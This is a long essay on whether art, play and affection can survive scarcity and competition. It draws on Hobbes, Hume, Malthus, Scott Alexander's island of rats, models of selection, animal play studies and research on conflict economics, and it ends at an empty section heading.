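# Whether Art and Love Survive Scarcity and Competition

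## The argument that art and love depend on plenty

Philosophers and economists have long argued that art, play and affection need material plenty. They usually reason that people with more than enough have time for music, friendship and long evenings with their children. People who are short of food or safety have to compete for what they need, which leaves little time or goodwill for anything else. Pessimists add that plenty never lasts, because a population grows until it has used up its surplus. If all of this is right, art and love exist only in times of plenty, and a world that became crowded and competitive enough would lose them.

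The argument draws mostly on three British writers, who only partly agree. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *The Leviathan* (1651), listed arts and letters among the things missing where everyone fears everyone else, but he blamed insecurity more than want. David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), pictured a world so abundant that people had nothing to do but make music and keep each other company. He thought that extreme want suspends the rules of property, but did not claim that it suspends affection. The clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), wrote that want drives out benevolence and the gentler feelings, but he retracted much of this in the last two chapters of the same book.

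### Hobbes on fear

Hobbes imagined people living with no government strong enough to restrain them. He reasoned that they would be roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or ganging up, and so each would have about the same hope of getting what he wants. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to take it, and perhaps to kill him, so the sensible precaution is to strike first. Hobbes found three causes of quarrel. Men attack for gain because of competition, for safety because of distrust, which he called "diffidence", and over slights because of glory.

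War in Hobbes's sense does not require fighting. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. He argued that while such a war lasts, nobody has a reason to work, "because the fruit thereof is uncertain", so there is no farming, shipping or large buildings, and "no arts; no letters; no society".

So the arts disappear because nobody can count on keeping what they make. Scarcity matters only through the first cause of quarrel, and even that doesn't require hunger, since two men can quarrel over the same pleasant farm. By this reasoning, a rich country without a government would lose its arts, while a poor one with a firm government could keep them. Hobbes is also an awkward source for the claim that plenty brings peace. He wrote in chapter 17 that man is "most troublesome when he is most at ease", because that is when he likes to show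 off his wisdom and meddle with those who govern.

He also made two exceptions. He believed that the peoples of America, whom he knew only at second hand, had no government except that of small families, which natural desire held together, so family attachment survives even the war of all against all. Kings permanently face each other "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts, guns and spies, but they do not bring the same misery on their subjects, because each protects the work done inside his borders. Art can therefore survive within states that compete fiercely with each other.

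### Hume's two extremes

Hume wanted to show that justice, by which he chiefly meant respect for property, exists because it is useful, so he imagined circumstances in which it would be useless. He first supposed that nature gave everyone whatever they could wish for without work. Music, poetry and contemplation would then be a person's only business, and "Conversation, mirth, and friendship his sole amusement". Every other social virtue would flourish, but nobody would think of property, just as nobody now claims to own the air.

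Hume then considered the opposite case, a society so short of necessities that most of its members will die whatever they do. There, he argued, the strict laws of justice give way to self-preservation. After a shipwreck, a man may grab whatever will keep him afloat, whoever owned it. People starving in a besieged city will not die out of respect for property rights. Even in milder shortages, the authorities open private granaries without asking the owners.

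Hume describes art and friendship flourishing in plenty, but he does not say that they fail in want, only that the rules of property do. He allowed the desperate to use every means that prudence can dictate "or humanity permit", so humanity still sets a limit. In one of his examples, starving people act rather cooperatively, as a crowd forces an equal division of bread during a famine.

Hume also considered a case between the two extremes, which the plenty argument tends to skip. In it, human needs stay as they are, but everyone cares for others as much as for himself. Property would then be as pointless as in paradise. Hume thought families already come close to this, and that the closer the affection, the less their members distinguish mine from yours. On this view, affection can partly substitute for plenty. Hume doubted that a war of all against all had ever existed, partly because people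 grow up in families, which train them to some rule of conduct. He placed ordinary society in the middle, where nature gives little for free but labour can extract a great deal.

### Malthus against Godwin

The strongest statement that scarcity destroys love came out of a dispute over William Godwin's *Political Justice* (1793). Godwin, a radical philosopher, had argued that selfishness, fraud and envy grow out of the system of property. If people lived in plenty and shared it equally, he wrote, these vices would die out, no one would have to guard "his little store", and the mind would be free for thought.

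Malthus answered by assuming that Godwin's ideal society existed and working out how its population and food supply would grow. He imagined a Britain without war, property or vice, whose seven million people shared their food out of pure benevolence. Because nobody would worry about how to feed a family, the population would double every 25 years, as he said it had in the northern states of America. He allowed food production to rise in each 25-year period by as much as the island produced at the start, which he thought impossibly generous. After *n* periods, there would be 7 × 2ⁿ million people and enough food for 7 × (*n* + 1) million.

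| Years | Population (millions) | Food enough for (millions) | Unprovided for (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 77 |

By the fiftieth year in Malthus's account, benevolence, which plenty had nourished, is "repressed by the chilling breath of want", and self-preservation "expels all the softer and more exalted emotions of the soul". People pluck the corn before it is ripe or hide more than their share, and mothers of large families no longer get help. A few kind people hold out for a while before giving in to self-love. Malthus did not mention art in this passage. The closest he came was Godwin's free and thinking mind, which disappears along with the plenty.

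Malthus knew that the missing millions could never have existed, since misery would have kept the population down to its food supply all along. He used them to measure the pressure of population on food. In his story, the hungry community calls a convention, divides the land and protects each person's stock with severe penalties. It then makes every man support his own children, and Malthus derived marriage from this rule. People born later into large families find everything already owned and have to sell their labour. When many compete for little work, they take "a bare subsistence" and sickness checks their families, but when the demand for labour grows quickly, they live in comfort and raise more children. The result, he said, is a society much like every existing one, rather than Hobbes's war. This is a far milder outcome than the fifty-year passage suggests. Existing societies also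 produced poetry, including Wordsworth and Coleridge's *Lyrical Ballads*, published in the same year as Malthus's essay.

Malthus revised the book for decades, and in the sixth edition, of 1826, he kept the "chilling breath" passage almost word for word, though it now started from a population of 11 million. But he dropped a line from 1798 predicting that "rapine and murder must reign at large", and he no longer named death among the penalties for theft. He seems to have still believed that want destroys benevolence, but to have become less sure that it leads to slaughter.

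Malthus also made a case for the other side in the first edition. In chapter 18 he argued that bodily need first wakes the mind, and that want has often "given wings to the imagination of the poet". He thought leisure does most people more harm than good. In chapter 19 he argued that sorrow and distress "soften and humanize the heart", that unbroken prosperity tends to degrade character, and that warm-hearted people are as common in the lowest social ranks as in the highest.

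These chapters and chapter 10 can both be right if the effect of hardship depends on how severe it is. Malthus suggested this when he wrote that extreme poverty and great riches may be equally bad for the mind and that the middle ranks do best. But he had little evidence for any of it. In the fifty-year passage, he deduced what would happen on an imaginary island rather than describing a real hungry community. In the later chapters, he was trying to explain why a good God permits hardship, which gave him a reason to look for its benefits. His main observation there is that younger brothers are often said to be more talented than elder ones.

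### Four claims inside the argument

The modern version of the argument adds an idea that is faint in these writers, which is that competition can replace one kind of person or group with another. With that included, it contains four claims:

1. Numbers grow until they use up any surplus.
2. At that limit, competition removes whatever does not pay.
3. Want turns people against each other.
4. Art and love do not pay.

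Malthus supplied the first claim, that a population ends up at the *subsistence level*, the income at which it can just maintain its numbers. For a farming village, that is a harvest just large enough for the average couple to raise two children to adulthood. Godwin attacked this claim in his 1820 book *Of Population*, disputing how fast mankind can increase.

The historian Bret Devereaux tested this argument against the record in a post on his blog ACOUP, *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*. He accepts the logic, given the premises and unlimited time, but rejects the premises. Farming populations grew slowly. New techniques, trade, mills and draught animals could raise output per person for centuries before population caught up, and a plague or an invasion often came first. Later came the demographic transition, in which birth rates fall as countries grow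 richer and more educated. Devereaux expects world population to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, which farmers can already feed. This is good evidence that surpluses can last as long as states and economic systems do, but weaker evidence about the very long run, because low birth rates are recent. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dream time" because he expects its wealth per person to be temporary.

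Devereaux also makes a point that weakens the link between the first claim and the second. Suppose an invention raises the harvest and the population grows until grain per person is back where it was. Some of the extra people do not need to farm. They can make pots, tools or roof tiles, or build an aqueduct, so an ordinary family eating the same 3,000 calories may now live in a better house with clean water. The elite may instead take the extra labour for wars and palaces. Either way, a society at its food limit can still feed people who do not grow food, and some of them may be artists.

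The second claim needs two definitions. A *good that does not pay* is an activity or attachment that someone values for itself and that puts them at a disadvantage in the competition for resources or offspring. For example, a father might turn down a promotion with longer hours to keep his evenings with his daughter. *Slack* means resources beyond what survival requires, which let a less efficient type persist. A bookseller who owns her building can keep a shelf of poetry that hardly anyone buys, while a rival who pays market rent needs the shelf for bestsellers.

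The second claim is that art disappears when there is no longer any surplus to support it. The essayist Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, illustrated it with an island of rats that give up art as the island fills. Hobbes had an early form of the idea. He remarked that people who would gladly live "within modest bounds" cannot last long by defence alone if some of their neighbours enjoy conquest. Such people can disappear through defeat, even if they never change their minds about how to live.

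The third claim is therefore separate from the other three. Even if want never made anyone cruel, goods that do not help people survive or reproduce could slowly disappear among kind people, because neighbours less devoted to those goods had more surviving children. Want could also make everyone vicious within a month in a rich country that had a failed harvest but no population problem. Evidence of generosity in a famine counts against the third claim but does not affect the other three.

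The fourth claim gets the least argument, though much of the case depends on it. If parental love keeps children alive, or if singing together helps a village defend itself, then competition at the limit will spread them. Malthus's own story suggests this, since scarcity makes his islanders insist that fathers support their children. The first two claims could therefore both be true even if competition was making people more affectionate.

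### Hunger, poverty and selection

"Scarcity" covers at least three different pressures, which work at different speeds. Acute want is a shortage of food or safety that lasts from days to a few years, as in a siege, and hunger of this kind affects a person within weeks. Poverty changes customs over years, such as how much people give at weddings, whether a village can keep a fiddler, and when a son can afford to marry. Poverty is chronic when people live near subsistence for a lifetime or for generations, which gives them time to build habits around it that nobody could improvise in a bad winter.

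Selection changes the make-up of a population over generations, as types that get more resources or leave more descendants displace the others. *Selection pressure* is the rate at which this happens. For example, if landlords on a street auction every lease each spring, a café that lets chess players sit all afternoon over one coffee will soon be outbid and close. It may last for decades if leases run for twenty years.

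Musical families can decline very slowly. Suppose that they leave 1% fewer descendants per generation than unmusical ones, and that children always take after their parents. The ratio of musical to unmusical families then halves in about 69 generations, or about 1,700 years. If they leave 10% fewer, it halves in under seven generations, or roughly 165 years. If the children of unmusical families learn songs from their neighbours, the decline may never happen.

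Evidence about one of these pressures is therefore weak evidence about the others. A concert in a starving city shows that hunger had not yet stopped the musicians, but not whether musical families would leave as many descendants as others over the next thousand years. A people that has stayed poor for centuries and kept its songs is better evidence on that point, but it is still ambiguous. Perhaps singing helped people survive or reproduce enough to make up for the time and effort it took, or perhaps selection was too weak to remove it. Malthus conflated the three pressures in a couple of pages. His timetable of fifty years comes from population growth, the "chilling breath" is something a hungry person feels, and the convention that ends the crisis is a change of custom.

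## How competition removes activities that do not pay

Alexander's island story begins when a few rats arrive in a place with more food than they can eat. They lounge about and compose great works of art. Each has a dozen children, and within a couple of generations there are ten thousand rats, which is the island's *carrying capacity*, the largest population its resources can support. From then on, some rats in every generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat composes anything, and any sect that tries to bring art back dies out within a few generations.

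This happens even if no rat dislikes art. The same process removes rats who limit themselves to two children per couple, or who ration the island's nuts to make them last. Alexander granted that real evolution is not quite this Malthusian, but he thought many human rivalries work similarly. Garment makers in a cutthroat trade may all want to pay their workers more, but any one of them who does so has to raise his prices and goes bankrupt.

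Competition between firms has limits that competition on the island lacks, because firms need customers and workers. In another of Alexander's examples, an Ethiopian coffee plantation struggling to survive cannot let its coffee get too bad, or Americans will stop buying it, and it cannot treat its workers too badly, or they will leave. These limits can weaken quickly, even if nobody's values change. If a baby boom leaves five people applying for every job, the plantation can cut wages. If it finds a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill without their knowing why, competition pushes it to use the pesticide.

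### How long it takes

Alexander gave no figures for the rats' decline, but the arithmetic is the same as for the musical families. If making art reduces a rat's surviving offspring by 5%, the ratio of artists to other rats is multiplied by 0.95 in each generation. For a fractional reduction *s* and a starting ratio *R*₀, the ratio after *t* generations is *R*₀ × (1 − *s*)ᵗ. If 99% of the rats are artists at the start, half are artists after about 90 generations, and 1% after about 180.

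If those who make art have only 0.1% fewer offspring, selection takes about 4,600 generations to reduce the share making art from 99% to half. For people, at 25 years to a generation, that is 115,000 years, more than a third of the time since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Farming reached Britain about 6,500 years ago, or 260 generations, according to Devereaux's ACOUP post. Selection could have reduced a habit in Britain from 99% of people to half in that time if people with the habit had about 1.8% fewer surviving children in every generation.

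The outcome therefore depends largely on how much a family loses by practicing an art, which the story does not specify. A family may lose nothing by singing while weeding, but a lot by sending its best worker away for seven years to learn the lute. Over a few thousand years, competition at the limit removes the arts that cause large losses and hardly affects those that cause small ones.

### Share and numbers

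Artists become a smaller share of the population even when resources are abundant. Suppose 99 artists and one non-artist land on the island. Until the island is full, non-artists double in number every generation, while artists multiply by 1.9, or 5% less.

| Generation | All rats | Artists | Artists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| 7 | 8,977 | 8,849 | 98.6% |
| 90 | 10,000 | 4,950 | 49.5% |
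| 180 | 10,000 | 96 | 1% |
| 270 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |

During the first seven generations, the artists' share of the population falls at the same rate as it would on a full island, yet their numbers rise almost ninetyfold. Once the island is full, their numbers can only fall. At first they lose fewer than ten rats a generation, because nearly all their competitors are artists too. By the end they lose almost 5% of their number each generation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats a falling share and falling numbers as two senses of being outcompeted.

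Population growth keeps the number of artists from falling only if it outweighs their disadvantage in having children. By common rough estimates, the world's population grew from about 5 million 12,000 years ago to about 1 billion in 1800, or about 1% per generation. At that rate, people with a habit that left them with 0.5% fewer children would have grown in number but shrunk as a share of the population. People with a habit that left them with 5% fewer children would have dwindled almost as fast as on a full island, unless others took up the habit.

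Abundance can also make art less of a reproductive disadvantage. Alexander compared the present age to a dead whale on the deep sea floor, which gives the first animals to find it far more food than they can use. While food is plentiful, a rat that spends an hour composing misses no meals, so its art may not reduce its number of offspring. This effect could matter more than growth, but it ends when the faster breeders have multiplied enough to use up the surplus food.

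### Recruits

The least realistic assumption so far is that children always take after their parents. Suppose instead that a fraction *u* of non-artist rats' children take up art in each generation, while artists' children all remain artists. If artists make up a share *p* of the population and have a reproductive disadvantage *s*, selection lowers their share by about *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*) per generation, and recruits raise it by about *u* × (1 − *p*). These effects balance when *p* = *u*/*s*. If the disadvantage is 5% and one in a thousand non-artists' children takes up art, artists settle at 2% of the population. With one recruit per hundred, they settle at 20%, and with one in twenty, the whole population eventually consists of artists.

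Alexander's later post *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) describes a case of this balance. A solar flare hits a planet once in an eon and kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Shields raise an animal's energy needs by 1%, so between flares the unshielded animals take over until the only shielded ones left are recent mutants, even though the species needs them to survive the next flare. If one birth in 100,000 produces such a mutant, and needing 1% more food reduces an animal's offspring by 1%, about one animal in a thousand will survive that flare.

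People pick up songs and hobbies from each other far more often than genes mutate. Suppose that a tenth of the children of non-artists take up art and a fifth of artists' children drop it. If artists have as many children as everyone else, a third of the population will eventually be artists. If they have 5% fewer, 31% will be. When a habit spreads this easily between families, it stays almost as common even if the people who practice it have moderately fewer children.

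Learning can also destroy an art much faster than selection would. If people copy richer neighbours who have no time for music, half of the artists' children may give it up while only one in a hundred other children takes it up. At those rates, the share of artists falls from 99% to about 2% in roughly eight generations, almost entirely because people change their habits. Alexander's story allows for this, since his thrifty sect begins with rats who abandon art.

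### Whether people lived at the limit

The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested the Malthusian premise in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. As Malthus's theory predicts, population density rose strongly with better land and an earlier start in farming, but neither had a clear effect on income per person. However, the income figures are rough estimates and cover only a few dozen countries. Even if incomes were similar everywhere, that would not mean everyone was close to starvation.

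Devereaux's main evidence against the premise is that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began. It would have levelled off if people had reached a fixed limit. He does find Malthusian pressure in particular places, such as Europe, where crowding pushed wages down before the Black Death and wages often rose after it. But he doubts that hunger explains the plague, which he thinks would have been about as deadly if Europe had had 10 or 15% fewer people. He cites late medieval peasants, who often owned more than Roman ones, as one example of people growing better off at their food limit.

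The two findings are compatible. If new techniques kept raising the limit slowly and population followed close behind, population would keep growing while incomes stayed flat. This differs little from a fixed limit for art, because growth of 1% per generation is too slow to preserve anything that takes a lot of time or resources. Devereaux's point about peasants' possessions matters more, since a family with some comforts can give up an evening's work without losing a child.

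Marriage customs affect how comfortably people live when population reaches its limit. Ross Emmett, in *Malthus With Institutions*, follows the economist Jeff Young in distinguishing two models in Malthus. In the simpler one, land is scarce and open to everyone, and population grows until people are miserable. The other adds property, trade and marriage, and people end up at subsistence only if land runs short faster than techniques and capital improve, or if too few of them plan ahead or want luxuries. Emmett finds the start of this second model in Malthus's 1798 essay. Malthus thought that hunger, disease and war alone held down the numbers of hunters and herders, while in Europe the main check was prudence, even among the poor. He describes a man considering marriage who asks himself, "Will he not lower his rank in life?"

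A woman who has a child every two and a half years until she is 40 will have about nine children if she marries at 18, and five or six if she marries at 26. A village where most women marry later can feed its children better on the same land. Emmett is interpreting Malthus and does not measure how much late marriage raised incomes.

Property makes delaying marriage different from the restraint of the rats who limited their families and vanished. On the rats' island, the food that one pair leaves uneaten goes to everyone else's young. Where people own property, a couple who marry before they have land or steady wages may see more of their children die, because the neighbours don't have to feed them. Waiting may then leave the couple with as many surviving children as marrying early would have.

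Property does not end the competition, though, because couples now compete for farms and cottages. A fiddler who practises instead of earning, and so marries two years later than his brother, will have nearly one child fewer out of five or six. That reduction of around 14% is far larger than the 5% assumed for the rats, even if nobody in the village is hungry. But a young couple who put off marriage to save for books or a good fiddle help keep their village's population down, which can help preserve the comfort that allows people to pursue such interests.

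### Play and song when food is plentiful

Biologists have tested something like the beginning of the rat story. In *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* (2002), Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues gave extra food to wild meerkats of different ages for four to eight weeks. The fed animals played more than twice as often as the others. They had more energy, and the time they saved on foraging did not fully explain the difference. Weight gain over six weeks predicted play, but daily weight gain did not.

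The young of many other mammals also play more when they have more food. *Fruit Availability and Maternal Energy Expenditure Associated With Infant Independence*, a 2025 paper on colobus monkeys, lists studies that found this in deer, ground squirrels, gorillas, humans and several kinds of monkey.

Sharpe and colleagues concluded that play must be adaptive because meerkats play even though it uses energy. This assumes that selection would have removed a habit that used energy without helping animals survive or reproduce, which is the claim the rat story illustrates. The feeding experiment shows that play takes energy, but it did not test whether playful pups leave more offspring as adults.

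In the summer of 2017, researchers in Uganda's Kibale forest saw adult chimpanzees tickling and chasing each other every day, sometimes for hours. Normally they saw this once every week or two. Machanda and Sabbi, in *Playing with the kids is important work for chimpanzee mothers*, say that a favourite fruit was unusually plentiful that season. To see whether food was the reason, Sabbi, Kurilla and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological variation in adult social play reveals a hidden cost of motherhood*, examined ten years of records containing nearly 4,000 bouts of adult play. Adults played more when their diet contained more high-quality fruit. When their diet was poor, most adult play fell to near zero, but mothers kept playing with their young.

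Machanda and Sabbi found that female chimpanzees played more than males, especially in lean months. They had expected the reverse because males are the more sociable sex. Chimpanzees split into small groups when food is short, so a mother is often alone with her young and is their only playmate. Monkey mothers, whose groups stay together, hardly ever play with their babies. This suggests that chimpanzee mothers keep playing because their young need it, and that scarcity removes play that nobody depends on.

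Orangutan mothers use extra energy so that their infants can play with other infants. Jacobson, Ashbury and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal ranging strategies facilitate offspring social play at energetic cost*, followed 31 mother-infant pairs in Borneo over 15 years. Mothers travelled farther and fed less on days when they met a neighbour than on days alone, and the difference was larger when the infants played together. Mothers already tended to move towards the neighbour's home area the day before a meeting. They seem to gain little from these meetings, since they do not groom each other or form alliances. The study was observational, so something else about those days may explain part of the extra travel. Shared food is a less likely explanation, because the forest has few big fruit trees that would draw two mothers to the same spot.

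Food does not always matter this much. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a 2024 study of young orangutans, found that social play increased with the fruit supply at one site, by at most a few minutes a day, and did not vary with the fruit supply at another. Even long shortages did not stop social play completely.

All these animals changed their behaviour within weeks or months, so the studies show how individuals respond to extra food. Bengalese finches are better evidence of change across generations. Bird-keepers in Japan bred them from wild white-rumped munias over about 250 years, for their plumage and their willingness to raise other birds' chicks. There is no record that anyone bred them for their singing, yet *Behavioural Factors Governing Song Complexity in Bengalese Finches* (Okanoya, 2012) describes how the males now sing louder and more varied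 songs than wild munias.

Okanoya measured this by dividing the number of different notes in a song by the number of different transitions between them. A song whose notes always come in the same order scores 1, and a random one scores close to 0. The finches averaged 0.33 and the munias 0.61. Both have eight or nine kinds of note, but the finches use roughly 28 different transitions and the munias about 14.

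Okanoya suspected that elaborate singing is dangerous in the wild because it attracts predators and distracts the singer, but attacks were too rare for his team to count. He had more evidence that wild munias' songs stay simple because females need to recognise their own species by its song. Wild munias often live among similar species, and in three populations in Taiwan, songs were simpler where the species mixed more. When keepers choose the pairs, a male can sing unusual songs without being mistaken for another species.

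Safety alone would not have made the songs more complex. Okanoya proposed that females' preference for complex songs was the other cause. Females that heard complex songs carried more nesting material than those that heard simple ones, although each group had only four birds. When eight females could choose, four preferred the complex song, one preferred the simple song, and three had no clear preference. If keepers bred from the pairs that nested best, males with complex songs may have had more offspring in captivity.

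*To Tame a Songbird* (Farias-Virgens, Peede and colleagues, 2025) compared the genomes of the two birds and found weaker signs of selection on stress and aggression in the finches, along with new signs of selection in genes related to reward. Domestication seems to have replaced one set of pressures with another. So although the finches are good evidence that a safer life can lead to richer song, they offer little support for the idea that song flourishes when nothing rewards it.

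Slack may also give a species time to develop a trait that helps only once it is complete. Alexander describes another imaginary planet in Slate Star Codex, where an eye needs three parts. Each part raises an animal's food needs by 1%, and none works without the others. Under fierce competition, an animal with one part always loses to an animal with none. Under weaker competition, it may survive long enough to have descendants with all three, which then outcompete all the others. With no competition, eyes would appear now and then but would not spread. Tenure similarly lets a researcher spend ten years on one hard problem while colleagues elsewhere publish a fashionable paper every few months.

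### What slack lets decay

Traits that selection maintains can decay when selection weakens. Animals in dark caves have lost their sight many times, which Darwin attributed to disuse. In a sunlit river, a fish with a damaged eye gene is likely to starve or be eaten. In a dark cave it does as well as its neighbours, so the damage can spread by chance. If parental love has lasted because it keeps children alive, a long period of plenty in which neglected children also survive could erode it in the same way.

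Blind cave fish are a doubtful example of this, however. Eyes use a lot of energy, and caves often have little food, so fish without eyes may have had an advantage. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* (Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) modelled a cave into which sighted fish keep swimming from outside, like the recruits in the rat story. It estimated that blind fish would need an advantage of at least 0.5%, and perhaps as much as 50%, for blindness to take over in the Mexican species studied. A 2023 genetic study, *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, also found signs that selection, rather than disuse alone, removed the eyes. These fish may therefore be a real case of Alexander's rats, in which hardship removed a trait that used a lot of energy and was no longer useful.

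Colour loss is a clearer example of decay. In 2025, *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish* measured the ratio of mutations that alter a protein to mutations that don't. This ratio is near 1 when selection does not act on a gene and well below 1 when selection removes harmful mutations. In a pale Chinese cavefish, selection had relaxed most on genes used mainly for pigment, which averaged 0.547, compared with 0.246 for pigment genes that also have other functions. In a surface fish, the figures were 0.251 and 0.186.

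Decay of this sort is usually slow. In *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits*, a wide review, Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026) conclude that selection removes traits that reduce an animal's survival or reproduction, while traits that merely stop mattering fade more gradually as mutations build up. If one birth in 100,000 lost the capacity for parental love, and the loss made no difference to survival, it would take about 69,000 generations for half the population to lose it, or about 1.7 million years in people. The loss would be much faster if love also took resources from parents and no longer brought a return, because selection would then act against it even in comfortable times.

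Lost traits can also come back. Forni and colleagues report that stick insects regained wings after their common ancestor had lost them, and that birds still have the early steps of tooth development. The genes behind a lost trait often survive because they also do something else. If music depends on the same hearing and timing that people need for speech, the ability to make it could survive many generations in which nobody sang.

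## Whether scarcity causes violence

Malthus expected hungry neighbours to rob each other, while Hobbes thought two men could fight over a pleasant farm even if neither was hungry. A simple economic model allows for both possibilities. Suppose two villages want the same pasture, and each decides how many days of labour to take from farming and spend fighting for it. The model, which economists call a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock, assumes that a village's chance of winning equals its share of the total days spent fighting. If one village fights for 30 days and the other for 10, the first has a 75% chance of getting the pasture.

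### How much two villages will fight

Let *V* be the value of the pasture and *w* the value of a day's lost work. If the first village fights for *x* days and the second for *y*, the first can expect to gain *V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *w* × *x*.

One more day of fighting raises the village's chance of winning by about *y*/(*x* + *y*)². It keeps adding days until that extra chance is worth no more than a day's work, which happens when *V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = *w*. Because the villages are alike, they fight for the same number of days. Setting *y* = *x* gives *V*/(4*x*) = *w*, so each village fights for *V*/(4*w*) days.

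If the pasture is worth 1,000 sacks of grain and a day's work produces two, each village fights for 125 days and gives up 250 sacks. With an even chance of winning, each gains 250 sacks on average. Both would do better to split the pasture peacefully and get 500 sacks each. But if one village stops fighting, the other can take everything with one day's fighting, so the split needs someone to enforce it, which was Hobbes's argument for government.

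Scarcity can increase fighting by making work less rewarding. If a blight cuts the yield of a day's work to one sack, each village fights for 250 days. Scarcity can also make the pasture more valuable. If every other pasture dries up and this one becomes worth 2,000 sacks, each village again fights for 250 days. But a drought that halves both the yield of a day's work and the value of the pasture doesn't change the amount of fighting. Hunger alone doesn't change it either in this model, because if hungry people care twice as much about every sack, the pasture and the work they give up to fight both matter twice as much. However, the model leaves out desperation. A family that will starve without the pasture may gamble on fighting even when the average return is poor.

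A windfall can also cause fighting. If someone finds gold under the pasture and the land's value rises tenfold, the villages fight ten times as much. Economists call it an opportunity cost effect when low pay for peaceful work means people give up less by fighting, and a rapacity effect when a more valuable prize means they have more to gain.

### Coffee, oil and cattle

In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), Dube and Vargas looked for both effects in Colombia's civil war, using the country's two largest exports, coffee and oil. According to their earlier paper, *Resource Curse in Reverse*, larger harvests in Brazil and Vietnam cut the world price of coffee by 73% between 1998 and 2003. Events in Colombia's towns did not cause that fall, which makes it a good natural experiment. Wages dropped and violence rose more in municipalities that grew more coffee. When the price of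 oil rose, violence increased more in the oil region.

The likely reason for the difference is that coffee needs many workers and oil needs few. When coffee prices fall, pickers earn less and so have less to lose by joining an armed group. Higher oil prices have little effect on most people's wages but bring in more money for local governments. Vanden Eynde and Vargas (2025), in *Climate change, natural resources, and conflict*, explain that until 2012 Colombian municipalities received royalties tied to their output, and that armed groups extorted this money by abducting officials, among other methods. Dube and Vargas found the same contrast between farm goods and natural resources in six other industries.

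The pattern also holds outside Colombia. Vanden Eynde and Vargas cite Blair, Christensen and Rudkin's review of 46 natural experiments, which found that conflict tends to decrease when farm prices rise and increase when oil and mineral prices rise. The effect is harder to see in country-level data. Bazzi and Blattman found that changes in export prices did not start new wars, and that rising prices made existing wars shorter and less intense. A government that earns more from oil can also spend more on suppressing rebels.

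Armed groups that exploit a valuable resource can have reasons to keep order. How they exploit it depends partly on how easy it is to hide. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, when demand rose for coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics, armed groups protected the mines and taxed the output. Miners can conceal gold, so when demand for gold rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings.

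Both shortage and plenty increase cattle raiding in East Africa. *Weathering Conflict* (Jensen, Lopez-Rivas and colleagues, 2025) combined satellite measurements of pasture with 40 seasons of records from herding households in Kenya and Ethiopia. Poor pasture led to more raids in dry seasons, while good pasture led to more raids in the rainy seasons that followed. Drought insurance reduced raiding on average, but Vanden Eynde and Vargas note that it made raids more likely when pasture was plentiful, perhaps because insured herders took more risks.

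Shortage seems especially dangerous when it hits one group and spares its neighbours. Many African herders graze their animals on farmers' fields after the harvest, which suits both groups. McGuirk and Nunn found that drought on the herders' own land drives them into the fields before the harvest, and fighting breaks out there. The drought leaves the herders with less to lose by fighting, while the farmers' land is worth as much as before. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, in *Climate change and conflict*, add that drought has a weaker effect on this fighting where herders are better represented in the national government. They also cite evidence that ethnic conflict in Africa is especially likely when a group with little political power gets less rain than a more powerful neighbour.

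### Fear of the next bad year

In *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (1992), the anthropologists Carol and Melvin Ember tested whether unpredictable disasters and chronic shortage predicted war in a standard sample of 186 mostly preindustrial societies. Coders read ethnographers' accounts and rated how often each society went to war, how often events such as droughts or pests destroyed its food, and whether people went hungry in ordinary years. A history of unpredictable disasters strongly predicted more war. Teaching children to mistrust others was a weaker predictor, and chronic shortage did not predict war. The Embers suggested that people fight to take resources from enemies as protection against future disasters.

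One explanation comes from the contest model. Where everyone is always poor, work produces little, but there is also little to seize. People whose crops fail one year in ten have more reason to seize a valley whose crops fail in different years. They may do so in a year when they are eating well, so this violence is closer to the kind Hobbes attributed to fear than to the kind Malthus attributed to hunger.

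These are correlations between societies, and they depend on how coders read accounts that ethnographers wrote for other purposes. War can also cause famine, though not drought. Ember later found the same pattern in eastern African societies without a state, but in those with one, the relationships were generally the opposite.

Skeletal evidence of violence doesn't depend on anyone's description. Allen, Bettinger and colleagues (2016), in *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California*, counted wounds from arrows and other sharp weapons in records of 3,939 burials at 127 sites, dating from about 420 to 1720. They estimated the productivity of each language group's territory from satellite data on plant growth. Sharp-weapon wounds were more common in less productive territories, and productivity explained about 30% of the variation between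 groups.

Head injuries from blunt weapons showed no such pattern. Only 24% definitely dated from around the time of death, compared with 94% of the sharp wounds, so many may have come from fights that people expected to survive. If Allen and colleagues did measure scarcity, it was associated with lethal violence but not with nonlethal fighting.

They had doubts about this themselves. If people had spread out so that everyone got about the same amount of food for their effort, a poor territory would have had fewer people, but they would have been no hungrier. Malthus's theory predicts the same thing. The violence might then have come from distance, because people on poor land roam widely, have vague borders, and know little about their neighbours or how those neighbours punish poachers. The paper's title therefore claims more than the evidence supports. The evidence shows that people killed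 each other more often on poor land, but the killers may have been as well fed as anyone else.

### Hotter and drier years

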